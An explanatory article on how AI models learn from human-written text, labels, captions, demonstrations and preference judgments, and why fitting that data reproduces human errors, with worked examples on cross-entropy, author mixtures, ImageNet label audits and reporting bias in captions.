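# What AI models learn from human writing, labels and preference judgments, and how that limits what they know

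## Human-made training data and how models learn from it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from material that people made: web pages and books, labels and captions, answers written on request, and judgments about which of two answers is better. Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit that material. The material reflects what those people knew, but also their mistakes, their omissions and any instructions they had, so a model can fit its data very well and still say false things.

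The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon because, although it is very long, it is only a few metres wide. Suppose a developer goes to three sources for human answers to the question of whether the wall is visible from there.

One source of training data is existing text. The claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon was in print decades before anyone flew there, and a large collection of text will contain pages that repeat it, correct it and joke about it. Another source is a hired writer, who may look up the question and write "No", or may remember a schoolbook and write "Yes". Whichever answer they write goes into the dataset. The last source is a judge, who sees a bare "No" next to a friendly paragraph explaining that the wall's great length makes it visible, and clicks on the answer that seems better.

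Each of these records shows what a person did: published a sentence, wrote an answer or clicked a button. Facts about the Moon get into the data only through what those people knew or checked. They are often right, but nothing in the record shows when they are.

### What a model is and how it produces a response

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of openly documented language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

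Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives its probability. So for any input, the model implicitly defines a probability distribution over responses, in which every possible response has a probability and the probabilities add up to 1. For the question about the wall, a model might assign 60% to "No" and 40% to "Yes".

The loss measures how badly a model fits its training data, and training changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower it. For text, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the record contains. If the recorded answer is "No" and the model gave it 60%, the loss on that answer is about 0.51; at 5%, the loss would be about 3.0. The formula doesn't include whether the recorded answer is true, so if the recorded answer were "Yes" instead, the training step would make "Yes" more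 likely.

To produce a response, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the 60/40 split above, a temperature of 0.5 gives roughly 69/31, and a temperature of 2 gives roughly 55/45. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token every time. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's parameters or which token is most likely, so if a model puts most of its probability on a false answer, lowering the temperature makes that answer more frequent.

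### Five kinds of human data

**Running text** is by far the largest kind of human-made training data. It comes from journalists, scientists, hobbyists and people arguing on forums, most of whom wrote for human readers, under whatever instructions and deadlines their own work imposed. Developers decide what to keep. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates, added a large stock of academic PDFs, and repeated documents they rated higher in quality. Commercial developers say less about their data. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the training data of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic (machine-generated) data.

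People assign **class labels** by looking at an item and choosing from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog", or "positive review" or "negative review". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this kind of labelling in their work on InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model and forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they had workers mark yes or no for whether an answer contained made-up information or harmful advice, and rate its overall quality from 1 to 7. A worker who is unsure, or who thinks neither option fits, cannot record that on a yes-or-no form.

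**Image captions** pair a picture with a sentence about it. Some are written by the person who posted the picture, for readers who can see it, so they may give only the place or the occasion. Others are written by paid workers who were told to describe what the picture shows.

**Demonstrations** are responses that people write for a model to imitate. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how often candidates ranked answers the way OpenAI's researchers did. The contractors answered about 13,000 prompts (the text a user submits), most of which they had also written. They were told to infer what the user wanted, to keep truthfulness and possible harm in mind, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Most of the answers were short. For prompts that contractors had written, half of the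 answers had 18 tokens or fewer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) drew on OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers, and No Robots, a smaller one written by expert workers.

**Pairwise preferences** record which of two responses a judge liked better. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. While they were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so these training comparisons were not meant to judge truth alone. Ouyang and colleagues write that they reversed this order for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

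Judges may also have little time. One rater of Google's Gemini told The Guardian that her limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words (quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). For Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, the limit was sometimes three minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Raters' expertise also varies. At one time, guidelines instructed Gemini raters to skip prompts that needed knowledge they lacked, such as coding or mathematics, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Android Authority.

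It is less clear how these ratings affected the models. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a Google statement that raters' feedback helps the company measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". The time limits are good evidence about the conditions in which people judge answers at a large company, but weaker evidence about what Gemini learned.

Demonstrations and preferences also no longer have to come from people. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues took many prompts from real users but had other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write the responses. They built preference pairs without a judge, treating an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as preferred and an answer from a model with 0.6 billion as rejected, on the assumption that the larger model does better. *Sycophantic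 Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another set of pairs in the Olmo 3 family, for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from a pool of 23 open models. Since those models had learned from human text, the data they produced still depends on human work, through one or more intermediate models.

### The usual order of training

Developers generally train a language model in four stages, each of which starts from the parameters that the previous one produced.

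Text prediction comes first and takes most of the effort. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think it took about 47 days, against about 9 for everything afterwards. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, such a model continues a text and does not answer it. Given the question about the wall and nothing else, it might well go on with a second question from the same imaginary forum post. (The line is a little blurred in practice, because developers now mix some instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of this stage, as Ettinger and colleagues did.)

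The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations. The data now consists of prompts with responses, but the loss is unchanged. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents a similar recipe, describes it as the same next-token prediction. The model learns to answer because it is now trained to predict answers.

The third stage is preference training. In the InstructGPT version, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use human comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of response that judges preferred. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The reward model calculates each score from the prompt and response alone, without looking anything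 up. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains a common alternative, direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

The last stage trains the model on tasks with checkable outcomes, where an automatic test of correctness supplies the reward. Lambert and colleagues introduced this method under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". InstructGPT had no such stage. The table compares InstructGPT's training recipe with that of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, using figures from Ouyang and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues.

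| Stage | What training makes more likely | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Think (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | The next token of a document | GPT-3, trained on internet text | About 6 trillion tokens |
| Imitation | The recorded response | About 13,000 prompts; contractors wrote the responses | About 2.3 million examples; models wrote most responses |
| Preference training | Responses like the preferred ones | About 33,000 prompts; contractors ranked the responses | About 200,000 pairs; larger model's answer over smaller model's |
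| Checkable outcomes | Responses that pass a test | None | About 105,000 prompts; programs or a judge model gave the reward |

Not all models go through every stage. Ettinger and colleagues also trained an experimental version, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying the last stage directly to the base model.

### How checkable outcomes differ from the rest

In the first three stages, the standard for a good output comes from what people, or models used in their place, wrote or preferred. In the last stage, a response counts as good if it passes the test, even if no one has ever written or approved anything like it.

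In the tests for Olmo 3, for example, a program checks mathematics by putting the model's final answer into a standard form and comparing it with a reference answer. It returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, a program runs the model's solution against a set of test cases. For instructions such as a required number of paragraphs, small functions check each requirement.

The model attempts each problem several times, and training compares the attempts. Suppose it tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, they all earn the average reward and the model learns nothing from them. Ettinger and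 colleagues discard such groups. The method therefore works only if the model sometimes finds a right answer by itself.

People still have to choose the problems and settle the reference answers, and if a reference answer is wrong, training rewards wrong solutions. For much of the Olmo 3 code data, models wrote both the solutions and the test cases. Ettinger and colleagues then kept the problems whose solution passed more than 80% of its tests and threw out the tests it failed. This checks that the solutions and tests agree, which is useful but does not prove that either is right.

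Not everything in this last stage has a checkable outcome. About a fifth of the Olmo 3 Think prompts at this point were general chat, and another language model scored the responses from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a related practice, in which a model scores a response against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Rewards of this kind are still judgments, so "checkable outcomes" below means only automatic tests of correctness, such as a unit test (a small program that checks one piece of code) or a proof checker.

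### Three comparisons

Three different gaps can open between human data and good answers, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

**Human responses against the truth.** This comparison is between the human response distribution and the truth. The distribution gives the probability of each response that the people behind the data would give to an input. If asked about the wall, perhaps 55% of them would say no, 35% would say yes, and the rest would say they don't know. The comparison applies to running text, labels, captions and demonstrations, since people state or describe something in all of them.

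**Recorded responses against the valid set.** The valid set contains every response to an input that would be correct or acceptable, whether or not anyone recorded it. In the wall example, it includes "No", "No, it is far too narrow", the same answer in Mandarin, and many others. A dataset may hold just one of these responses, which can be entirely true and still cover very little of the valid set.

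A judge's choice between answers depends on what the judge knows, how much time they have, and what the instructions prioritize, none of which determines whether an answer is correct. A judge can therefore prefer a friendly answer that is wrong, or reject a correct one because it is curt. Automatic tests can also approve incorrect work, since a program can pass every test case and still contain a bug that none of them covers.

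## What a model trained by prediction converges to

Text prediction and imitation of demonstrations both minimize cross-entropy loss, so the same mathematics describes what they approximate. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it exactly, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each response matches how often people give that response. Real models only come near this optimum.

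Suppose many people answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?", and 70% write Canberra, which is correct, 25% write Sydney and 5% write Melbourne. A model that fits these answers perfectly outputs Canberra 70% of the time. A model that nearly always outputs Canberra is correct more often, but its loss on these answers is higher.

### Why the loss is lowest at the human distribution

Call the input x and a response y. People give the response with probability p(y|x), and the model gives it probability q(y|x). The loss on one recorded response is −log q(y|x), so the average over a very large number of writers is

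L = −Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x)

where the sum runs over every possible response. To see what makes L small, split the logarithm into two parts: −log q = −log p + log(p/q). Putting this into the sum gives

L = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the human response distribution, measures how varied people's responses are and is 0 if everyone writes the same thing. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities q when people's responses follow p.

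Training can reduce only the KL, because q doesn't appear in the entropy. The KL is never negative, and it is 0 only if q equals p for every response. This follows from the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only when t = 1. Setting t = q/p gives −KL = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ q − Σ p, and the right-hand side can't exceed 0 because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. *TokenPB* (2026), a robotics paper, proves the same result and states the condition that the minimum is over all possible functions, not just those that a particular network can represent.

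In the capital example, the entropy is 0.746 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that matches the writers has a KL of 0, so its loss is also 0.746 nats, the lowest possible. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) calls this minimum the irreducible loss.

A model that gives Canberra 98% and the other two cities 1% each has a loss of only 0.02 when the recorded answer is Canberra, against 0.36 for the matching model. But 30% of the recorded answers are Sydney or Melbourne, and its loss on each of those is 4.61. Its average loss is 1.396, nearly twice the matching model's. Even a small step towards the truth raises the average loss, to 0.754 for a model that gives Canberra 75%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 5%. A model that gives Canberra 100% has an infinite loss.

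The lowest loss a model can reach depends on how much people disagree, not on whether they are right. If everyone wrote that Australia's capital is Sydney, the entropy would be 0, and a model that always predicted Sydney would get a perfect score even though the capital is Canberra.

Statisticians call losses with this property strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she really holds. Such a rule encourages honesty, but in language modelling the forecast is about what a writer will write next, so an honest forecast for the capital question includes a 25% chance of Sydney.

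Other strictly proper rules exist, but according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the logarithmic loss is essentially the only one that depends solely on the probability given to what occurred. This suits text well because software can calculate the loss without listing all the answers a person might have written. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so software can add up the loss one token at a time.

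The "people" in this result are whoever produced the training data, weighted by how much of their data developers kept. Repeating documents that a developer considers good, as the makers of Olmo 3 did, changes the distribution that the model approaches. Supervised fine-tuning then changes it to the distribution of the demonstration writers' responses. Preference training and training on checkable outcomes use different objectives, so the result doesn't apply to them.

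### Choosing a single answer

The matching model outputs Canberra 70% of the time only if the software samples from its probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5 (treating each city name as one token), it outputs Canberra about 88% of the time, Sydney 11% and Melbourne less than 1%. The lower temperature makes the answers more accurate, but only because most of the writers were right.

Lowering the temperature also makes the output less like what people write. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) points out that any method that always returns the same answer has infinite cross-entropy against people whose answers vary. This is a problem for someone simulating a survey, who needs the 25% of answers that say Sydney, but not for someone who just wants to know Australia's capital.

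Some models return a single number, such as a house price or a star rating, instead of a distribution, and developers train them with other losses. The choice of loss determines which summary of people's answers the model learns. Suppose seven people guess how many bones an adult has. Three say 200, two say 206 (the textbook count), one says 300 and one says 500.

| Loss | What minimises it | Result for the seven guesses |
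|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The mean response | About 259 |
| Absolute error | The median response | 206 |
| 0-1 loss (1 for any mismatch, 0 for a match) | The most common response | 200 |
| Cross-entropy | The whole distribution | 200 with probability 3/7, 206 with 2/7, 300 and 500 with 1/7 each |

Minimizing squared error produces a number that nobody gave. The median happens to be correct here, but if one of the two people who said 206 had said 200, the median would have been 200 as well. None of these losses depends on the true count.

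The choice of loss can make a well-informed forecaster look worse than an ignorant one. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the prices and gave the true mean each day, while another gave 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because the median price, which minimizes expected absolute error, was well below the mean. When the informed forecaster gave the median instead, the error fell to 0.86.

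### A mixture of authors

The 70/25/5 split describes a group, and few of its members would answer that way individually. Many know the capital and would write Canberra every time. The human response distribution is therefore a mixture over authors:

p(y|x) = Σ p(a|x) p(y|a,x)

The sum is over authors a. The term p(a|x) is the probability that author a is writing, given the text so far, and p(y|a,x) is the probability that this author would continue with y. Clues in the text about who is writing change p(a|x), and therefore change the best prediction.

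Suppose a quarter of the writers are experts, who always answer Canberra. The rest are laypeople, 60% of whom say Canberra, 33% Sydney and 7% Melbourne. Canberra's overall share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70, as before.

Now suppose that the question comes at the end of a page with footnotes. Experts use footnotes in 60% of their pages and laypeople in 5%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an expert wrote the page is

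(0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.80

so the probability of Canberra rises to 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92. If the page has slang in it instead, which we can say appears in 40% of laypeople's pages and 4% of experts', the probability that the writer is an expert drops to about 3%, and the probability of Canberra to 61%. Neither footnotes nor slang contain any information about Australia. They change the answer only because they are evidence about the author. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, and both predictions are optimal.

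Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether a trained network picks up on authors in this way. He invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions. He then trained a small language model on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without indicating who wrote each one.

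The model's articles contradicted one another, as the originals did, but each tended to keep to one author's beliefs. About 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third, close to the equal shares in the data. Andreas also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal values as input. It identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the values partway through an article. When he set the model's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, the output matched that kind of author 89% of the time.

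Clues about authors also affect larger models trained on the internet, which is much less tidy than the encyclopedia. Andreas describes results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most frequent answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts relevant to the questions, so the professor prompt didn't supply missing knowledge, and 42% of the answers under it were still wrong.

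Further training can have a similar effect. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% according to human graders. Training on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets of the same size brought no improvement. They argue that reliable sources resemble one another in the training text, so the model can represent them as a group, and a few examples are enough to shift it towards that group.

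That explanation fits the results but isn't the only one. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. The model may have partly learned to say no. On a separate set of questions about misconceptions, its score rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that text prediction teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is broadly right, the mixture over authors is still relevant to finished chatbots, even though later training has moved them away from the distribution of the original text.

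### How trained models differ from the ideal

Developers have only a finite sample of responses from the human response distribution. Minimising the loss on that sample amounts to maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded responses most probable. A perfectly flexible model would therefore match the proportions in the sample. The recorded share for Canberra would typically be off by about 10 percentage points with 20 answers to the capital question, and by about half a point with 10,000. With 20 answers there is also a 36% chance that nobody wrote Melbourne, and a model that fitted those answers exactly would then give Melbourne zero probability.

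Most inputs are rare in the training data. Many facts appear in only one or two documents, and a user's question may never have appeared in the same words. A model that fitted a single record exactly would repeat it with certainty. Real models use the same parameters for every input, so what they learn from one question also affects their answers to similar ones. This lets them answer new questions, but it also makes their probabilities for rare facts partly guesses, which is one source of hallucination.

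So a model trained on finite data won't match the 70/25/5 split exactly. The more important conclusion, that its target is what people wrote, still holds. More answers from the same population would make its estimate of the split more precise, but 30% of those answers would still be wrong.

Limited capacity is a different problem, and more data alone can't solve it. If no setting of the parameters reproduces the human distribution, training can at best find the setting with the smallest KL from it. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) analyzes this case for a model whose context is limited to a certain number of preceding tokens. At best, such a model matches the distribution of what people write given those tokens alone, which leaves a fixed gap from the distribution given the full context. In the example above, if the footnotes are too far back to be in the model's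 context and nothing else distinguishes the author, the model can't adapt to the author, so its best prediction for Canberra is 70% instead of 92%.

Capacity also affects tasks that have only one right answer. In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to reverse lists of words. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the correct output was a likely sentence, but 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It also correctly translated 42% of sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but 23% into a rare version that was no more complicated.

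McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input|output) × P(output), where P(output) is how common the output is in text. If a model had mastered reversal, P(input|output) would be zero for every wrong output, and it wouldn't matter how common the right one was. If the model is unsure how the input and output correspond, several outputs remain possible and the common ones have an advantage.

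These numbers are old, and they come from prompts that only asked for the answer. McCoy and colleagues note that better prompting can raise accuracy a lot, and they claim only that rare cases are harder than common ones, not that models can't do them. Still, the errors don't follow from the ideal optimum, because a model that had reached it would reverse rare sentences correctly wherever people do.

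Limited capacity doesn't always mean that a model learns less. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by running the rules. An observer with less power does better to learn about the larger shapes that form on the grid and how they move, although the rules never mention them. So even when the best possible output is an exact copy of the data's distribution, a model may learn things that played no part in producing the data. (Whether this lets it know more than the people it learned from is a separate question.)

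The derivation is least informative for inputs unlike the training data. It applies to a single input, whereas training minimises the average loss over many. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) shows that this average weights each context by how often it occurs in the data. A context that never occurs has zero weight, so two models can both have the lowest possible loss and still give opposite answers to it. For such a context, the mathematics doesn't even establish that a model approximates what people would write. That may still be true of a particular model, but only experiments can show it.

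Joshi and colleagues ran one such experiment with arithmetic. They invented four symbols, each with a true meaning and a false one (addition and subtraction, for example), and trained a small model on equations labelled with the name of an imaginary author. Three authors used all four symbols. Four others never used the last symbol, so the model had no examples of what they would write with it.

In one version, two of the three authors who used every symbol were mostly truthful throughout, and the third was mostly untruthful. The model extended this pattern to the new symbol, giving true answers for authors who had been truthful so far and false answers for those who hadn't. In the other version, each of the three was truthful about only two symbols, with little overlap between them. The model's answers showed no clear pattern, and it tended to give false answers even for the most truthful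 of the other four authors. It had seen true equations for every symbol in both versions, but the truthful authors had enough in common for it to treat them as a group only in the first. Unlike this training data, real text has no author labels, so a language model must first infer the author from style and content.

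## Mistakes, disagreement and omissions in labels and captions

Image classifiers usually train with the same cross-entropy loss as language models, so their predictions also approach the distribution of what people recorded. They predict from a fixed list of classes, which makes it easier to work out when a model can recover the truth from imperfect labels.

A label can be wrong or incomplete for three reasons. Random errors, such as a slip of the mouse, vary from person to person and mostly cancel out when a developer combines many people's labels. Systematic errors are mistakes that many people share, such as confusing two snakes that look alike, so combining labels doesn't remove them. Finally, an item can be ambiguous, so that no single label is right, as when a photo shows both a keyboard and the desk it sits on.

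### When wrong labels cancel out

Suppose annotators sort photos into ten classes and label photos of wolves correctly only 40% of the time. If their errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each of those classes gets about 6.7% of the labels. A model that matches these proportions gives "wolf" six times the probability of any other class. Picking the most probable class therefore gives the right answer, even though most of the labels were wrong.

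With K classes and an error rate of e, the correct label has a share of 1 − e and each wrong label has e/(K − 1). The correct label leads as long as

e < (K − 1)/K

which is 90% for ten classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that below this threshold, certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows.

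Now suppose 40% of annotators still say "wolf", but 55% say "husky" and 5% say something else. They are right as often as before, but the most common label is now wrong, so more labels make the model more likely to learn "husky". The chance that "wolf" gets more votes than "husky" is about 24% with 10 labels, about 5% with 100, and less than one in a million with 1,000.

What a model learns from annotators therefore depends both on their accuracy and on whether any single wrong label is more common than the right one. The votes alone aren't enough to tell whether this is the case, because a photo showing both a wolf and a husky could produce the same 55/40 split.

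Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much random label error a network tolerates. For each correctly labelled example in the handwritten digit dataset MNIST, they added 100 examples with random labels. The network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. The random labels were spread across ten digits, so the correct digit had about 11 labels and each wrong one had about 10. This small lead would explain why the network needed more data as the noise increased. Rolnick and colleagues also got good results when the errors favoured easily confused classes, so the errors don't have to be spread perfectly evenly.

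Human labeling mistakes are rarely spread evenly across the possible wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) point out in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that people are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. They examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio, and concluded that most of the errors were systematic.

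### What audits of ImageNet found

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Its makers searched the internet for pictures of each class, then asked annotators whether that class was present in each picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the annotators were validating a proposed label, not classifying the image.

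This makes some mistakes likely. Someone who sees a feather boa and the question "Is this a quill?" may well say yes, although they would have chosen "feather boa" from a list. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and reports a school bus labelled "passenger car". The procedure also records only one label per image, and some classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

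Several groups have since checked the 50,000 images that researchers use for testing:

| Audit | Who judged the labels | Original labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Crowd workers, on 5,440 images that software had flagged | About 6% of all images |
| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | Experts, on a sample of flagged and unflagged images | Nearly 20% |
| Beyer and colleagues, 2020 | Crowd workers, on 24,889 images where models and labels did not all agree | About 10% of images with a valid label |
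| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | Seven trained annotators, on all images | About 12% |

The most recent of these comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Its 12% is made up of the 8.3% of images that belong in a different class and the 3.8% that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions of error. Northcutt and colleagues counted an image as an error if its label was correct but another label applied equally well. Judging by their experts' percentages, about half of the 20% are images like this, which are ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

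Audits find more images with several valid labels when annotators look harder. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of images had more than one valid label, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier audits. They first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and the results depended on each annotator's patience. They then changed the rule so that annotators marked only objects that stand out on first viewing.

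Some of the errors would remain no matter how many non-experts voted on the labels. One photo labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical to the viper unless you are an expert. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the species by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also cite a finding that one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels for such fine distinctions.

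### Whether models learn the mistakes

A model trained to fit labels should reproduce their systematic errors and any habits of the labelling procedure. Beyer and colleagues found a case of this in photos labelled "desktop computer". Most of these photos also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that chose at random among the valid labels would match the recorded one about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time because they had learned which of several correct answers the dataset tends to contain.

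The 2026 relabelling allows a more direct comparison. On single-label images, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, was more accurate than OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 when the original label was right (97% against 81%) but less accurate when it was wrong (36% against 46%). This is what one would expect if EVA-02 had learned the errors in the ImageNet labels. But the annotators saw suggestions from other general-purpose models while checking their work, which may have biased the new labels in favour of models like GPT-5.4.

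Northcutt and colleagues report an even sharper reversal on images that crowd workers had relabelled. Of 34 models, the one that ranked first on the original labels ranked 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. They attribute this to larger models fitting the pattern of errors more closely. But the way the images and corrections were selected may account for part of the reversal. A related network, ResNet-50, had flagged the images, and its top suggestion was the only correction that workers could choose. Across the whole test set, the corrections barely changed the ranking.

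Training for longer on the same flawed labels can also reduce accuracy. Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and scored it on their new labels. Its accuracy was 82.5% after 90 passes over the data and 81.6% after 900. They then removed the training images whose labels conflicted with another model's predictions, about 10% of the total, and used a loss that allows several labels per image. With these changes, accuracy rose from 83.1% after 90 passes to 84.1% after 900.

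### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers often combine several annotators' answers by majority vote. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for laptop and notebook computers. If 55% of annotators label an image "laptop" and 45% label it "notebook", a majority vote records only "laptop", and a model trained on that label learns to give "laptop" a probability near 100%. Training on all the votes instead moves the probabilities towards 55% and 45%, which better describe what people call the object.

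Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that developers should stop treating disagreement between annotators as noise by default. People may disagree because a question is subjective or because several answers are plausible, and a single "ground truth" hides this. She therefore lists public datasets that keep the individual answers. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) makes the broader claim stated in its title.

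Taken literally, that claim is too strong for the snake, which was a sidewinder whatever anyone called it, but it fits the laptop much better. Keeping the individual votes preserves information that a majority vote discards, but it doesn't distinguish ambiguity from a shared mistake. Volkov and colleagues could identify the snake only because they had evidence from outside the picture.

### What people leave out

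Even an accurate caption can omit most of what a picture shows. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the difference between how often things occur and how often people mention them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes that year, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

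Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for such omissions. People leave out what a reader already knows or can infer, so they mention a pencil's colour if it is blue but not if it is yellow. They also choose topics that interest others. The colour of sheep is a well-known example. Hal Daumé reports in a blog post, *language bias and black sheep* (2016), that "black sheep" outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English, partly because of the idiom.

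A language model can still learn that most sheep are white, because it can predict different words for the gaps in "most sheep are ..." and "the ... sheep of the family". Text also reveals common facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme note that "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and that "the tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have some.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text is less likely to give an object's colour if the object has one typical colour. Earlier studies had shown that small language models exaggerate such reporting biases, but *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that very large models, such as GPT-3, could overcome some of them. Reporting bias is therefore most serious when the missing information is also absent from the rest of the data.

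Captions are especially likely to leave things out because their readers can usually see the picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, measured this in LAION, a collection of about two billion images with text from web pages. They searched for words such as "left of", "three" and "not", then checked samples by hand to exclude irrelevant uses, such as "jeans under $25". They estimate that only 1.7% of captions state how many of something are visible in the image, and that spatial relations and negation each appear in about 0.1%. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

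### How image-text matching treats omissions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captions by matching them to images. One network turns an image x into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption y, and the similarity between the two lists gives a score s(x, y). Training takes a batch of N images with their N captions and asks which caption belongs to each image. For an image x with caption y, the loss is

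−log [exp s(x, y) / Σ exp s(x, y′)]

where the sum runs over all N captions y′ in the batch. A second loss of the same form asks which image belongs to each caption. This is called a contrastive objective, because a caption earns a low loss by scoring higher than the alternatives.

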